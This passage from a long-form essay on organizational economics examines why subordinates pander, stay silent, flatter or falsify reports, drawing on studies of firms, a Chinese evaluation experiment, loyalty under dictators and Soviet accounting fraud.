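This leaves the boss with an expected payoff of 5.75, when he would get 6 by letting the adviser choose. He could do slightly better, about 6.08, by committing to accept project two with probability one quarter, because she could then recommend honestly. But he would have to keep his word even when he wanted to reject her recommendation. Raising the value of doing nothing can also hurt him. As it rises from 5 to 5.5, the adviser panders more, and his expected payoff falls from 6 to 5.5. Above 5.5, he rejects everything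 she recommends.

Che and colleagues apply this to a university department that recommends job candidates to a dean, who could spend the money elsewhere. Suppose the dean knows only that a candidate from a famous school is worth between 0.5 and 1.5, and one from a lesser school between 0 and 1. If an empty post is worth 0.9 to the dean, their formula implies that the committee recommends the lesser-school candidate only if he is at least 1.4 times as good as the other. This helps him, because the dean would never hire him if the committee always recommended the better candidate. Since the committee recommends him only when he is clearly better, the dean accepts about 71 percent of the time when he is recommended.

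The adviser's bias toward the famous school is entirely strategic, and a dean who told her to be honest would make things worse for both candidates. If he wrongly believed that she always recommended the better candidate, she would want him to know that she was pandering. Prendergast's worker, by contrast, gains nothing from having her boss notice that she matches his opinion.

Che and colleagues get their clearest results under technical conditions on how the projects' values vary, and they assume the adviser knows those values exactly. They also show that whenever the adviser would pander, letting her decide is better than only taking her advice. That result depends on the adviser and the decision-maker ranking the projects the same way. In Prendergast's theory, by contrast, conformity leads firms to take decisions away from workers.

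### Bad news that stays below

Both theories involve a subordinate who speaks, but she can also say nothing, particularly when the news is bad. Levitt and Snyder (1997), in *Is no news bad news?*, examine a worker who learns early whether her project is likely to succeed. The firm can get a warning from her at no extra cost only if it then does nothing that changes the project's outcome. If it steps in, the result is poorer evidence of how hard she worked at the start, so her incentive to work weakens. Even a firm that measures results therefore has to pay for early warnings it can act on.

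Psychologists offer a simpler reason for silence. People dislike delivering bad news to anyone, a tendency called the *mum effect*, and some would stay silent even if their boss had no power over their pay. Several studies from the 1960s and 1970s found that subordinates play down negative information when reporting upward. In some of these studies, those who wanted promotion or distrusted their supervisor did so most, which suggests that rewards matter too, but the evidence on this is inconsistent.

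For *An Exploratory Study of Employee Silence*, Milliken, Morrison and Hewlin (2003) interviewed 40 full-time employees from consulting, finance, advertising and other industries. Thirty-four of them, or 85 percent, recalled at least one occasion when they had felt unable to raise an important concern with their bosses. Only 51 percent said they were generally comfortable speaking up, while 23 percent said they were not. The rest could speak only to certain people or about certain subjects.

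The most common subject they avoided was the competence or performance of a colleague or boss, which 37.5 percent mentioned. Another 35 percent mentioned problems with how the organization worked, or ideas for improving it. A supervisor may badly need his subordinates' help with both, because he can't easily judge his own competence and they see daily how the work goes wrong.

The most common reason people gave for staying silent was fear that others would see them as troublemakers or complainers, and that this would damage relationships they valued. One man in information systems had raised a concern about company policies and was told to shut up. He couldn't afford to lose his job, and said the experience had made him a "yes man". A consultant who thought a senior colleague was incompetent worried about looking like a complainer, but she also didn't want to hurt his feelings.

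Milliken and colleagues add that an employee labeled a complainer can lose her influence because her coworkers stop listening to her. Someone who wants to improve the firm may therefore save her objections for later. Morris's honest adviser made a similar calculation when arguing against a good road in order to keep the mayor's trust.

The numbers need careful interpretation because the interviewees were part-time business students who had volunteered for a study about speaking to superiors, with a raffle for a restaurant voucher as a reward. A question about whether something has ever happened will also get many more yeses than one about last month. The study shows that such employees are familiar with staying silent and what they keep quiet about, but not how much information firms lose or how often the silent employees were right.

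Elizabeth Morrison, Kelly See and Caitlin Pan later studied why employees stay silent, using a laboratory experiment, a survey of healthcare workers and a survey across many industries. NYU Stern's *Why Employees Often Don't Speak Up* reports that their results point to feeling powerless as a main cause. This feeling had much less effect on employees who thought their supervisor was open to input, according to IEDP's summary of the research, *Why Don't Employees Speak-Up?* A supervisor who wants to hear bad news therefore has to do more than hide his own opinion, because an employee who can't tell what he thinks may also doubt that he wants to hear it.

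## Influence activities and performance reviews

Besides adjusting what they say or staying silent, subordinates can try to raise a supervisor's opinion of them by putting his assignments first, joining the project he cares about or making his tea. Economists call this kind of effort *influence activity*. Paul Milgrom and John Roberts divided it into two kinds in 1988, as de Janvry and colleagues explain. Productive influence activity is real work that the evaluator happens to see or value, while the nonproductive kind does nothing for the organization. For example, a Chinese civil servant might collect her supervisor's children from school, run his errands or even bribe him. Even productive influence activity can harm the organization, since it takes time from work that may matter more.

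### Why firms limit a boss's discretion

Milgrom and Roberts (1990) use the term *influence costs* for the losses that follow when people inside an organization try to sway its decisions for their own benefit. These include the time people spend trying, the bad decisions that result when they succeed, and whatever the organization gives up to stop them.

Milgrom and Roberts use the idea to explain why one giant firm doesn't do everything. Once a head office can move money from one division to another, every division has a reason to lobby for money and to defend what it has, whereas the owner of an independent firm has no head office to lobby. A giant firm that bought a smaller one could do worse than the two firms did separately, even if it planned to leave the smaller one alone and step in only when that would help, because its head office would also be able to step in when it shouldn't.

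One remedy is to give managers less discretion. Suppose two equally good clerks want the same office with a window. It makes no difference to the firm who gets it, but both clerks may spend weeks courting the manager. A rule that the longer-serving clerk chooses first removes the reason to do so without hurting the firm. Using the same rule for promotions would hurt the firm, because it would often put the wrong person in an important job. The case for rules is therefore strongest when a decision matters a lot to the employees and little to the firm.

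A manager can also limit access, for example by refusing to hear appeals once he has decided. But people with a stake in a decision are often the only ones who know the relevant facts, so a manager who shuts out lobbying also shuts out information. Milgrom and Roberts accept that an organization that restricts its managers' authority will have to give up some good decisions.

### A secret evaluator

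Influence activity is hard to study because people hide it and an employee who stays late to finish her boss's project may simply be hardworking. De Janvry and colleagues got around these problems by changing what employees knew about their evaluator.

The researchers worked with a Chinese program that hires more than 30,000 college graduates a year as clerks, teachers and nurses in rural townships. Competition for places is stiff, and most of the graduates hired hope to get a permanent post after their two-year contract. Each graduate has two supervisors of equal official rank, a Communist Party leader and an administrative leader, and both give her work. Normally only one evaluates her, and she knows which one. Officials told the researchers that they used a single evaluator to avoid the embarrassment of two leaders disagreeing sharply about the same person.

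In 2017 two provincial governments let the researchers change the evaluation system for all 3,785 of their graduates, who worked in 788 townships. For each graduate, the researchers randomly picked one of her two supervisors to be her evaluator. At the start of the year, they told two-thirds of the graduates which supervisor it was. The others knew only that each supervisor had an even chance of being the evaluator. The researchers didn't tell any supervisor whether he was the evaluator.

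In a simple model by de Janvry and colleagues, the graduate divides a fixed amount of time among work that both supervisors value, tasks that only one of them assigns or sees, and personal favors. Each activity becomes more burdensome the more she does of it. The organization benefits from both kinds of work but not from the favors. A supervisor's rating rises with the work both supervisors value and with the tasks and favors directed at him, but not with those directed at the other supervisor. If she knows who will evaluate her, she gets the full benefit of effort directed at him. If she doesn't, effort directed at either supervisor is worth only half as much to her, while the work both value is worth the same as before.

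In an invented version of the model, an hour of any activity that benefits a supervisor impresses him equally. A graduate who knows which of her two supervisors will evaluate her splits her time equally among common work, which benefits both, tasks for the evaluator and favors for him. If she doesn't know, she spends half her time on common work, a quarter on tasks and a quarter on favors, dividing the tasks and favors evenly between the supervisors. Useful work, meaning common work and tasks, rises from two-thirds of her time to three-quarters. The share of her time that benefits the other supervisor rises from a third to three-quarters, while the share that benefits the evaluator falls from all of it to three-quarters. With different numbers, the evaluator's rating of her could rise, because he gains from the extra common work.

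### What secrecy changed

About nine months later, the researchers asked both supervisors to rate each graduate from 1 to 7. When graduates had known who their evaluator was, he rated them 0.31 points higher than the other supervisor did, a gap of 0.24 standard deviations. An earlier summary, *Subjective evaluation and bureaucratic performance* (de Janvry, He and colleagues, 2022), put the gap at 0.22 points. When the evaluator's identity was secret, there was no statistically detectable gap. Since the researchers had chosen the evaluators at random, the simplest explanation is that graduates who knew the name directed their efforts at him. Some of their colleagues seem to have noticed. They hadn't been told who the evaluator was, but 57 percent picked him when asked which supervisor would give the higher rating.

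Secrecy also seems to have improved the graduates' work. Up to five colleagues rated each graduate anonymously, and their average rating was 0.22 points higher under secrecy, roughly the difference between graduates of four-year and three-year colleges. The rating from the supervisor who was not the evaluator rose by about the same amount, while the evaluator's rating hardly changed. Monthly pay was 2.3 percent higher, or about 49 yuan. Basic salaries are fixed, so the difference came from bonuses. Among nurses, who earn about 20 yuan for each night shift, the difference was 6.2 percent, equivalent to nearly six more night shifts a month.

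The evidence for productive influence activity is fairly direct. Graduates who knew who their evaluator was were 7 percentage points more likely to say that their most important task came from him, and they reported more improvement in the areas he considered important. Neither pattern appeared when the evaluator's identity was secret. The evidence for favors is indirect. About 15 percent of graduates said that managing relationships with their supervisors was the hardest part of the job, and secrecy reduced that share by 3 percentage points. De Janvry and colleagues are cautious about what this proves.

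The model counts tasks done for a single supervisor as fully useful work. The organization therefore gains from secrecy only because graduates do fewer favors, which is the part of the explanation with the weakest evidence. Graduates may also have worked longer when they had two people to impress, which the model rules out by holding their working time fixed.

### How far to trust the result

Evaluators who found out about their role might have treated the graduates differently, but the gap was almost the same whether or not they had known. About two-thirds of supervisors in the group with named evaluators said they hadn't known their role until they had finished their ratings. Some graduates might also have given up after learning that a hostile supervisor would evaluate them. But the researchers had asked every graduate beforehand which supervisor she would prefer as her evaluator, and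 graduates whose evaluator was kept secret still performed better than those who had drawn the one they preferred.

Attrition is a more serious concern. The researchers lost 929 graduates, or 24.5 percent, before the final survey, mostly because the graduate or one of her supervisors moved to another post. Others left for graduate school or after passing a civil service exam. Losses were similar in the two groups, which is reassuring. However, the 0.31 gap could be calculated only for graduates rated by both supervisors. There were 1,300 of them, roughly half of those who were supposed to know their evaluator's name. When De Janvry and colleagues adjusted for selective dropout, most estimates changed little, but those for pay became less precise.

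The main measure of performance, colleagues' ratings, was also subjective. Graduates had little reason to court these colleagues, whose views didn't count toward promotion, and most of them already had permanent posts, so they weren't competing with the graduates. But people may resent a coworker who fetches the boss's tea and rate her lower than her work deserves, so some of the improvement under secrecy could reflect less resentment. The pay results help address this concern, although some offices award bonuses by their own criteria. Night shifts are a cleaner measure, but the sample had only 193 nurses, and the estimate is too imprecise to rule out no effect.

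Older studies that de Janvry and colleagues cite offer some support. In one, reporters at a Chinese newspaper did better work when middle and top editors shared editorial decisions. In the Nigerian civil service, organizations that made more use of incentives and monitoring completed fewer public projects, especially when their officials were experienced. De Janvry and colleagues suggest that officials may learn over time how to win over their evaluators, although the Nigerian result is only a correlation.

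Keeping the evaluator's identity secret is easy, but it suits only some workplaces. It requires at least two people who know the employee's work about equally well, since an employee with only one boss always knows whom to please. If one supervisor is clearly the better judge and the organization can identify him, naming him may work just as well.

### Favorites and compressed ratings

Supervisors can distort ratings even when employees don't try to influence them. In a survey of 302 senior executives at large American companies, 84 percent said there was favoritism in their company and 23 percent admitted to practicing it (Robin, Rusinowska and Villeval, *Ingratiation*, 2014).

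Prendergast and Topel model a supervisor who cares about his subordinate's pay as well as his own. He may want her to earn more because he likes her, or less because he dislikes her. The firm also observes her work, but imprecisely, and fines him in proportion to the square of the difference between his rating and its own observation. The bias in his rating equals the strength of his feeling toward her times the amount each rating point adds to her pay, divided by the severity of the fine.

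Suppose a supervisor values an extra dollar for a favorite as much as ten cents for himself, and each rating point raises the favorite's pay by $100. Exaggerating by one point is then worth $10 to him. If the expected marginal cost of exaggerating starts at zero and rises by $5 with each point, he adds two points. If each rating point raised the favorite's pay by $200, he would add four. Prendergast and Topel cite a study of Navy supervisors who thought about the consequences of their ratings and distorted the ratings to get the outcomes they wanted.

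In the model, a supervisor's rating becomes more biased as more pay depends on it. If workers don't mind risk, the firm should therefore base pay only on its own observation, even when the supervisor's is more accurate, and use his rating only to decide which job suits the worker. Some managers follow a similar rule and keep appraisals separate from merit raises. The Chinese program couldn't separate the two, because the permanent job was itself the reward.

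In the model, supervisors enjoy having power over other people's pay, so letting them play favorites is a benefit the firm can charge them for. If the firm could charge the right price, and the only harm were the extra risk to workers, it would set incentives as though favoritism didn't exist. Favoritism weakens incentives only when something prevents this bargain, such as a supervisor's own dislike of risk. The model counts only the loss to the firm and the people in it, so an arrangement could be efficient in this sense and still be unfair to the employee whom the boss dislikes.

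A supervisor without favorites will also distort ratings if the firm checks them against its own impression and fines him for differences. Suppose everyone expects a worker to score 50, and chance affects a supervisor's impression as much as her talent does. If her work looks like a 70 to him, about half of the 20-point difference is probably chance, so his best guess of what the firm saw is 60. He reports 60 to avoid the fine. For the same reason, he gives 40 to a worker who looks like a 30. Psychologists have often found this narrowing of ratings, which they call *compression*. The supervisor shifts his report toward what he expects the firm to have seen, as Prendergast's yes-man did with his boss.

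Compression alone would do little damage here, because the firm could recover the supervisor's impressions by doubling each rating's distance from 50. But that would also double his favoritism, turning two extra points for a favorite into four. The firm can't remove the favoritism because it doesn't know whom he likes.

Prendergast and Topel assume that supervisors are as likely to dislike a subordinate as to like her. If most supervisors wish their subordinates well, ratings will be too high on average, and more inflated when more pay is at stake. People who have nothing at stake can be generous too. When the researchers in China asked colleagues whether a graduate's performance was in the top 10 percent of the organization, 71 percent of the answers were yes. The graduates had won their places against stiff competition, but it's unlikely that so many were in the top 10 percent.

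### Do ratings predict careers?

In the Chinese program, the evaluator's rating predicted whether a graduate got a permanent post. About 45 percent of the graduates rated by both supervisors got one, and each extra point from the evaluator was associated with an increase of about 7 percentage points in a graduate's chance. The other supervisor's rating added almost nothing to the prediction once the researchers accounted for the evaluator's.

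This confirms that the provincial governments kept their promise to rely on the evaluator, but it doesn't show that his rating identified the people who would do the job best. A rating that decides promotions will predict them even if flattery produced it. The other supervisor had also watched the graduate work, and a government looking only for the best recruits would probably have wanted his opinion too. A better test would compare the ratings with later work, judged by someone who had never seen the ratings.

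Secrecy didn't noticeably change the share of graduates who won permanent posts, which makes sense because it left the evaluator's average rating about the same. There was slight evidence that it helped graduates of four-year colleges, but its main benefit was in how people worked during the year.

### Flattery and the people who reward it

Favoritism may also begin with the subordinate. In the Chinese experiment, evaluators gave ratings 0.19 points higher to graduates from their own home county, but only when the graduates knew who the evaluator was. The evaluators knew whom they were rating in either case. De Janvry and colleagues infer that the shared background made it easier for graduates to win the evaluator over. This fits the argument of *Theorizing Favoritism* (2024), a review of research in several disciplines, that scholars have overemphasized supervisors as the cause of favoritism.

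Robin and colleagues studied a common form of flattery, agreeing with the boss, in a laboratory in Lyon with 500 students. The students first rated a painting, a piece of reggae, a carbon tax and a proposal to give illegal immigrants legal status, on scales from 1 to 100. They then played in groups of four. Three answered quiz questions, and the fourth, the payer, had to give 10 points to one of them and 5 to each of the others. The payer received a fixed amount and could look at the three players' quiz results, their opinions, both or neither. In the main version, the three learned the payer's opinion on one topic and could privately change their own before the payer saw it.

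When students' opinions had differed from the payer's, they moved closer in 57 percent of cases. To find out how much of this was strategic, Robin and colleagues ran another version in which chance decided who got the 10 points. Students still moved closer in 32 percent of cases, perhaps because they liked to agree or had become less sure of their opinions. Robin and colleagues conclude that most of the conformity was strategic, but by subtraction, the hope of a reward explains only 25 of the 57 percentage points. It explains slightly more than half of the distance students moved, since those playing for a reward closed 42 percent of the gap on average, compared with 19 percent when chance decided.

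Students were less likely to shift opinions that they had said were important to them. Yet they shifted readily on immigration, where 31 percent moved toward the payer all three times the topic came up and only 15 percent never did. Robin and colleagues suggest that people agree partly to avoid being punished for disagreeing, which is a greater risk on a divisive subject. The students shifted their opinions even though the high payment was worth only about 28 euro cents more per round than the low one.

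Most payers rewarded the best quiz performance, but a student whose opinion was closer to the payer's was more likely to get the 10 points. The payers had nothing to gain from this, and a taste for reggae isn't evidence of general knowledge. Prendergast's yes-man benefits because the boss's opinion is evidence about the work, but these students benefited because payers preferred people who seemed to think like them. Payers gave agreement less weight, but still some, when they knew that students could change their opinions.

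Robin and colleagues also tried to discourage flattery. Charging students 1 point to change an opinion reduced it. Giving all three students the same four questions made the quiz a better measure of ability but did not improve the ablest student's chances. Tying the payer's own earnings to the group's quiz results raised the importance of ability most, even though the quiz was over by the time the payer chose. Payers probably wanted to reward the person who had earned them the most. Tying earnings to results weakened the reward for agreement but did not remove it.

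Evidence from real firms is harder to interpret. Robin and colleagues cite a 2006 survey study of Forbes 500 companies by James Westphal and Ithai Stern, which found that managers who lacked elite credentials used personal influence instead to obtain board seats. A survey can't easily show whether flattery won them the seats, since managers who are good at pleasing people may also be good at other things boards want. A 2009 study by Oriana Bandiera and colleagues more strongly supports the laboratory result on incentives. Managers on a fixed wage favored workers they had social ties with, regardless of the workers' ability. When managers' pay depended on performance, able workers became more productive, especially those with no ties to the manager.

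## Courtiers, loyalty and competence under dictators

A dictator who trusts the wrong minister can lose power, and sometimes his life, while a supervisor who rewards the wrong subordinate loses some good work. The dictator therefore has more reason to find out what the people around him think, but they also have more reason to hide it.

The more power a ruler has over people, the more they fear displeasing him, and the harder it is for him to tell real support from pretense. The economist Ronald Wintrobe called this the *dictator's dilemma* in *The Political Economy of Dictatorship* (1998). Suppose 60 of a ruler's 100 officials support him, and all 60 praise him in public. If he is mild, perhaps four of the other 40 join in, so an official who praises him is sincere 94 percent of the time. If he is so harsh that all 100 praise him, he learns nothing from the praise, because the chance that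 any one of them is sincere is still 60 percent.

Wintrobe's ruler responds partly by buying loyalty. He gives supporters jobs and contracts worth more than they could get elsewhere, so they would lose out if he fell. He still can't be sure whose loyalty is real, because an opponent on a good salary will also take care to look loyal.

Timur Kuran, another economist, uses the term *preference falsification* for publicly stating a view one doesn't privately hold. It misleads other citizens as well as the ruler, since each discontented person may think she is almost alone. In a group of ten people who all dislike the government, the first might be willing to protest alone, the second once one person is protesting, the third once two are, and so on, so all ten end up protesting. If the second person needs two others to be protesting instead of one, nobody joins the first. The two groups look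 identical until somebody protests. Kuran used this kind of reasoning to explain why the 1989 revolutions in Eastern Europe surprised almost everyone, including many dissidents.

### Why a ruler may want a worse minister

In *Dictators and Their Viziers* (2011), Georgy Egorov and Konstantin Sonin argued that a threatened ruler may sensibly choose a less able minister, or vizier. The minister knows more than the ruler about whether his regime is in danger. If she warns him, he can give something up to stay safe, for example by making concessions. If she falsely tells him that all is well, he may fall, and the opposition may reward her. But if he survives, he will find out that she lied. She therefore betrays him only if she is fairly sure that he is in danger. An able minister is more often sure, so she is more likely to betray him.

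The 2011 model assumed that the minister always knew when the ruler was safe. In *Why Did Putin Invade Ukraine?*, Egorov and Sonin (2026) let her mistake safety for danger as well as danger for safety. To illustrate with invented numbers, suppose the regime is in danger 20 percent of the time. An able minister reads the situation correctly 95 percent of the time, and a mediocre one 75 percent. Half of all ministers secretly favor the opposition and would value a post under it at twice their present salary, but the ruler can't tell which ones. A minister who lies to him gets nothing if he survives.

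In 100 situations, the able minister sees danger 23 times and is right 19 of those times. If she favors the opposition, staying quiet gives her a 19 in 23 chance of an outcome worth two salaries to her. That averages about 1.65 salaries, more than the one salary she would earn by warning the dictator. The mediocre minister sees danger 35 times and is right only 15 of those times. Staying quiet is worth only about 0.86 of a salary to her, so she warns him even if she would like to see him gone.

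With an able minister, the ruler loses power 10.5 times in 100 on average, once because she misses the danger and 9.5 times because she hides it. With a mediocre one he loses power five times, but he takes precautions 35 times instead of 11.5, mostly when there is no danger. The mediocre minister is the better choice if losing power is more than about 4.3 times as bad for him as taking precautions. If it is more than 13 times as bad, he should take precautions every time and doesn't need a minister.

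This argument holds only if the opposition can reward a defector and the ruler can't identify the opposition's sympathizers. If he could, he would appoint an able minister who wasn't one. He must also be unable or unwilling to pay an able minister enough to keep her honest. In the example, doubling her salary would be enough. In *Why Yes Men Are So Incompetent* (The Moscow Times, 2013), Sonin called the original a "toy model" and compared it to the simplified atoms of school physics, which give a rough idea but no precise forecasts.

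### How repression makes it worse

Egorov and Sonin's newer paper extends the analysis over time. A ruler who represses his opponents faces fewer challenges, but he has more to fear if he loses, because his successor will expect him to be ruthless if he ever regains power and so has a strong reason to kill him. As losing becomes more dangerous, the ruler cares more about loyalty and appoints less able people. In the example, a ruler prefers the able minister if he thinks losing power is four times as bad as taking precautions, but the mediocre one if he thinks it is five times as bad.

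Egorov and Sonin conclude that a rational dictator can end up in an "informational bubble", surrounded by people he chose because they weren't very perceptive. Such people give poor advice on everything, including matters that have nothing to do with betrayal. A new ruler may start with brilliant colleagues and replace them as he grows afraid. Egorov and Sonin cite research that autocrats' policies tend to get worse toward the end of their rule, though aging or having no one able to say no could have the same effect. Francisco Franco brought in competent economic reformers in 1957–59, some two decades into his rule, but this apparent exception fits the theory because repression in Spain had fallen sharply by then.

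### Somewhere else to go

An able minister may also be less loyal because other people would hire her. Alexei Zakharov (2016), in *The Loyalty-Competence Trade-Off in Dictatorships and Outside Options for Subordinates*, models a subordinate who decides how loyal to be, knowing that a later ruler may employ her if this one falls. Suppose a finance minister has a 60 percent chance of keeping a good post under the next regime, and a party hack has a 10 percent chance. If the post is worth 100 to each of them, the minister expects to lose 40 if the ruler falls and the hack expects to lose 90, so the hack will do much more to keep the ruler in power.

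Zakharov finds that rulers who care about economic results hire abler people and lose power sooner. Rulers who put more weight on the future hire incompetent people more often. Dictators who last a long time therefore don't have better economies, and a regime's survival is a poor guide to its ministers' competence.

Both models assume that the danger comes from outside the ruler's court. The political scientist Scott Gehlbach is working with Zhaotian Luo and Spencer Pantoja on a model in which a minister can seize power herself. Gehlbach explains in *Dictators and Their Viziers, Absent and Present* that a ruler then weighs how much an able deputy would help him against how much he would have to pay her not to stage a coup. He usually picks someone neither too able nor too inept, such as Vyacheslav Molotov, Stalin's right-hand man. A ruler too incompetent to expect to win a power struggle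 may have no regular deputy at all, like Idi Amin in Uganda, who often served as his own defense minister. An able ruler can risk an able deputy, as Kemal Atatürk did in relying on İsmet İnönü for most of his fifteen years in power. The loyalty problem is thus worst for the least able rulers, who also need the most help.

### Praise as a signal of loyalty

If loyalty matters this much, officials will want to prove theirs, and ordinary praise proves nothing because anyone can offer it. Praise is more convincing when the person offering it gives something up to do so. Victor Shih studied this in China in his 2008 article "'Nauseating' Displays of Loyalty".

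Zeng's *Changing Manners of Displaying Loyalties through Ideological Campaigns in post-Deng China* summarizes the argument. After Mao's death, the Communist Party adopted norms against personality cults, so an official who praises a leader shamelessly may earn her colleagues' contempt. Rival factions also become unlikely to take her in if her patron falls. She loses little by this if she expects to stay with her patron, but a lot if she is keeping her options open. In Zakharov's terms, an able official can use flattery to give up some of her other prospects, and so make herself safer to employ.

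Shih tested the idea with provincial newspapers, whose content local party leaders closely supervise. He counted how often papers in 22 provinces echoed the "Three Represents", a slogan of the party leader Jiang Zemin, between 2000 and 2004. Papers in provinces run by Jiang's protégés echoed it more often. Economic development, a province's dependence on central money and its leaders' experience in propaganda work also made a difference. Shih concluded that Jiang used such campaigns to check whether his followers were still loyal, which helped him guard against a coup.

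Zeng repeated the analysis for 2005–2012 with 30 of China's 31 provincial units and got the opposite result. Provinces led by protégés of Jiang's successor, Hu Jintao, printed fewer articles mentioning Hu's slogan, the "Scientific Outlook of Development", than other provinces did. Provinces led by Jiang's old Shanghai associates printed fewer about the Three Represents. Zeng puts the differences at about 23 and 44 percent, but these are probably percentages of a standard deviation, because the analysis measured coverage in standard deviations from each year's average. The Shanghai result rests on only 16 of the 240 yearly observations.

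Zeng's explanation is that known protégés can show loyalty in other ways, such as voting with their patron in the Central Committee or protecting his family's businesses. Public praise matters more to officials without such ties, who hope to join the winning side. They had little reason to court Jiang, who launched his campaign shortly before retiring, but good reason to court Hu, who launched his early in his rule. This is plausible, but the two studies cover different leaders, slogans and periods, so it is hard to tell which difference mattered. If Zeng is right, a ruler who receives a lot of praise may be getting most of it from the people he has least reason to trust.

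Officials who flatter a leader can also lose the public's respect. The China Media Project recounts that Wuhan's party chief, Wang Zhonglin, ran into trouble for suggesting in 2020 that residents still recovering from the coronavirus epidemic should undergo "gratitude education" toward Xi Jinping.

Officials who praise the same patron may still compete with one another. According to *Rivals within Political Factions*, Chinese provincial leaders between 2000 and 2014 stayed loyal to their patron but spread bad news about rivals in their own faction. A ruler can learn about problems this way, although he hears about them from people competing with those rivals for promotion.

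### Choosing people who will agree

Prendergast's yes-man shades her reports because of how the firm pays her, but the firm doesn't hire her for being a yes-man. A dictator also chooses his subordinates, and he may choose people because they are less perceptive or have nowhere else to go.

Changing incentives does less good with ministers chosen for their poor judgment than it would in an office. A minister appointed mainly because she can't judge how weak the regime is won't become a good judge of it just because the ruler promises to welcome criticism. Hiding his opinion, as Hanson recommends to bosses, won't help much either. He would have to replace her with someone more competent, which is the risk he appointed her to avoid. Because he chose her for her poor judgment, the dictator in these models is responsible for his own ignorance in a way that Prendergast's boss isn't.

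### Putin and the invasion of Ukraine

Egorov and Sonin apply their theory to Vladimir Putin's invasion of Ukraine in February 2022. By then, Putin had come to rely more on old personal connections than on professional officials, and had given high government posts to as many as seven of his former bodyguards. Three days before the invasion, he questioned the members of his Security Council one by one on television about recognizing two breakaway regions of eastern Ukraine. Sergei Naryshkin, the head of foreign intelligence, stammered until Putin told him to speak plainly. In March, the White House said that Putin's advisers were too afraid to tell him how badly the war was going.

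None of this establishes that anyone misled Putin before he decided to invade. The televised meeting took place when his troops were already at the border, and the American claim concerned the fighting that followed. Egorov and Sonin describe the evidence of botched intelligence as anecdotal, and much of it comes from press reports. They also write that Putin ignored public and private warnings from military and foreign policy experts, which suggests that he had access to accurate advice and dismissed it. A ruler who does this may also have stopped promoting subordinates who disagree with him.

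Honest error is another possible explanation, since American officials, who had no wish to please Putin, also thought Kyiv might fall within days. Fear is the hardest explanation to document, because officials who shade their reports out of fear have good reason not to admit it.

Egorov and Sonin picked the paper's other examples, such as Saddam Hussein's invasion of Kuwait and the Argentine junta's seizure of the Falklands, because they ended badly, so these cases can't show how often dictators with loyal, mediocre advisers decide well. They acknowledge that there were arguments for each decision at the time, and that the United States, a democracy, badly underestimated the cost of invading Iraq in 2003.

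### Promotion for results in China

Some autocracies seem to promote people for what they achieve. The best-known evidence comes from China. Hongbin Li and Li-An Zhou reported in 2005 that, from 1979 to 1995, provincial leaders were more likely to be promoted, and less likely to lose their posts, if their provinces' economies grew faster. Many economists came to see Chinese officials as competing with one another to produce growth.

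Shih, Christopher Adolph and Mingxing Liu disputed this in 2012. They examined the party rank of Central Committee members from 1982 to 2002 and found no sign that growth had raised it, but found that ties to top leaders, education and success in collecting revenue had. The disagreement is partly about what counts as career success, since the earlier study looked at moves between posts and the later one at rank within the party.

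Ruixue Jia, Masayuki Kudamatsu and David Seim offered a partial reconciliation in 2015. They found that economic growth improved a provincial leader's chances of promotion more if the leader had a personal connection to one of the top leaders. One reading is that a ruler takes less risk in rewarding ability when he already trusts the person's loyalty. Connections may then support promotion on merit instead of replacing it.

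Pierre Landry, Xiaobo Lü and Haiyan Duan reported in 2018 that economic performance counted for more in promotions at the county level than at the provincial level. The loyalty models would predict this, because a county leader is in no position to overthrow the ruler. A ruler can therefore choose able people for local posts and safe ones for his inner circle. But local officials help compile growth figures, so rewarding them for growth gives them a reason to inflate the figures.

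## Inflated reports in command economies and the Great Leap Forward

An official whose promotion depends on figures he compiles himself can improve his prospects by falsifying them. Most managers in command economies, where the state sets production targets for nearly every factory and farm, were in this position. Harrison (2010), in *Forging Success*, describes the Soviet system. The Politburo, the Communist Party's ruling committee, set priorities. Planners turned these into quotas for ministries and provinces, which divided them among factories, farms and offices. Output reports went back up the same chain, and officials' pay and reputations depended mostly on how reported output compared with the plan.

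A factory director received a bonus for measured output, but the factory did the measuring, so her bonus depended on what her superiors believed she had produced. Her superiors also had targets to meet, and good news from subordinates helped them do so.

### The ratchet

According to interviews with emigrants in the 1950s, a Soviet factory director who missed the monthly plan by one percentage point lost a bonus worth 20 to 50 percent of basic salary. Beating the plan brought extra rewards, but planners then expected more the next time. Economists call this practice of basing each year's target on the previous year's result the *ratchet*.

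In an invented example, a director earns 10 rubles for each ton above her target, and next year's target equals whatever she reports this year. If she reports one more ton, she gains 10 rubles now and loses 10 next year. With a discount factor of 0.9, that loss is worth 9 rubles today, so the extra ton is worth only 1 ruble to her. She will probably decide it isn't worth the work. If she has an even chance of moving to another job before the new target applies, the extra ton is worth 5.50 rubles to her, because somebody else may inherit the target.

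A director who expects to stay therefore has a reason to under-report. If her factory can make 110 tons and the plan is 100, she reports 100 and hides the rest. If it can make only 95 the following year, she still reports 100, covering the gap from her hidden stock or, if that has run out, with five tons that don't exist. Harrison found this pattern in 16 cases of fraud for which he had figures. The lowest false claim was exactly 100 percent of the plan, and the median was 100.9 percent.

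Managers benefit from over-reporting when real output is below the target, or when they expect to leave before anyone raises the target. They also benefit if superiors reward record output more than steady compliance.

### Soviet accounting fraud

Russians called the fictional goods that managers added to their reports *pripiski*. Emigrants told researchers that small additions were common and large ones rare and dangerous. Harrison checked this against two sets of secret records, a summary of 59 trials from a crackdown in 1946–47 and 88 cases from 1943 to 1962 that party investigators had judged proven.

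These frauds went far beyond rounding up. Where Harrison could measure them, they averaged 25 percent of the plan in the trials and 22 percent in the party cases. The average party case cost the state nearly 1.7 million rubles, at a time when a typical public employee earned between 570 and 1,000 rubles a month. He infers that investigators ignored many more small frauds, possibly over a hundred for every case in the files. That figure is speculative, partly because it draws on a survey of misconduct among scientists, but a country with tens of thousands of enterprises probably had many more frauds than the files record.

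A factory usually needed help to tell a large lie, because the customer would notice missing goods. In August 1943 a tank factory in Cheliabinsk, in the Urals, reported that it had met its monthly plan, though it needed until 15 September to finish the tanks. At the end of September it was 44 percent short. The provincial party secretary knew this and told the director to catch up quietly by 5 October. The factory reported 100.3 percent of its plan on 2 October and finished on the 15th. Meanwhile, the minister congratulated the director on winning third prize in a national competition between factories. The workers knew the prize was undeserved and grumbled, which is probably how the scheme came out.

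Farm officials had more elaborate methods. In 1960 the Ovruch district of Ukraine was short of potatoes, so the state buying office gave local farms receipts for 2,000 tons it hadn't collected, at 340 rubles a ton. The farms promised to deliver the potatoes in the spring or pay 700 rubles a ton. By spring the potatoes were gone, so the farms paid. The farms could show that they had met their quota, and the buying office could show a profit on its sales. But the farms had lost 720,000 rubles, and the workers who were supposed to eat the potatoes went without.

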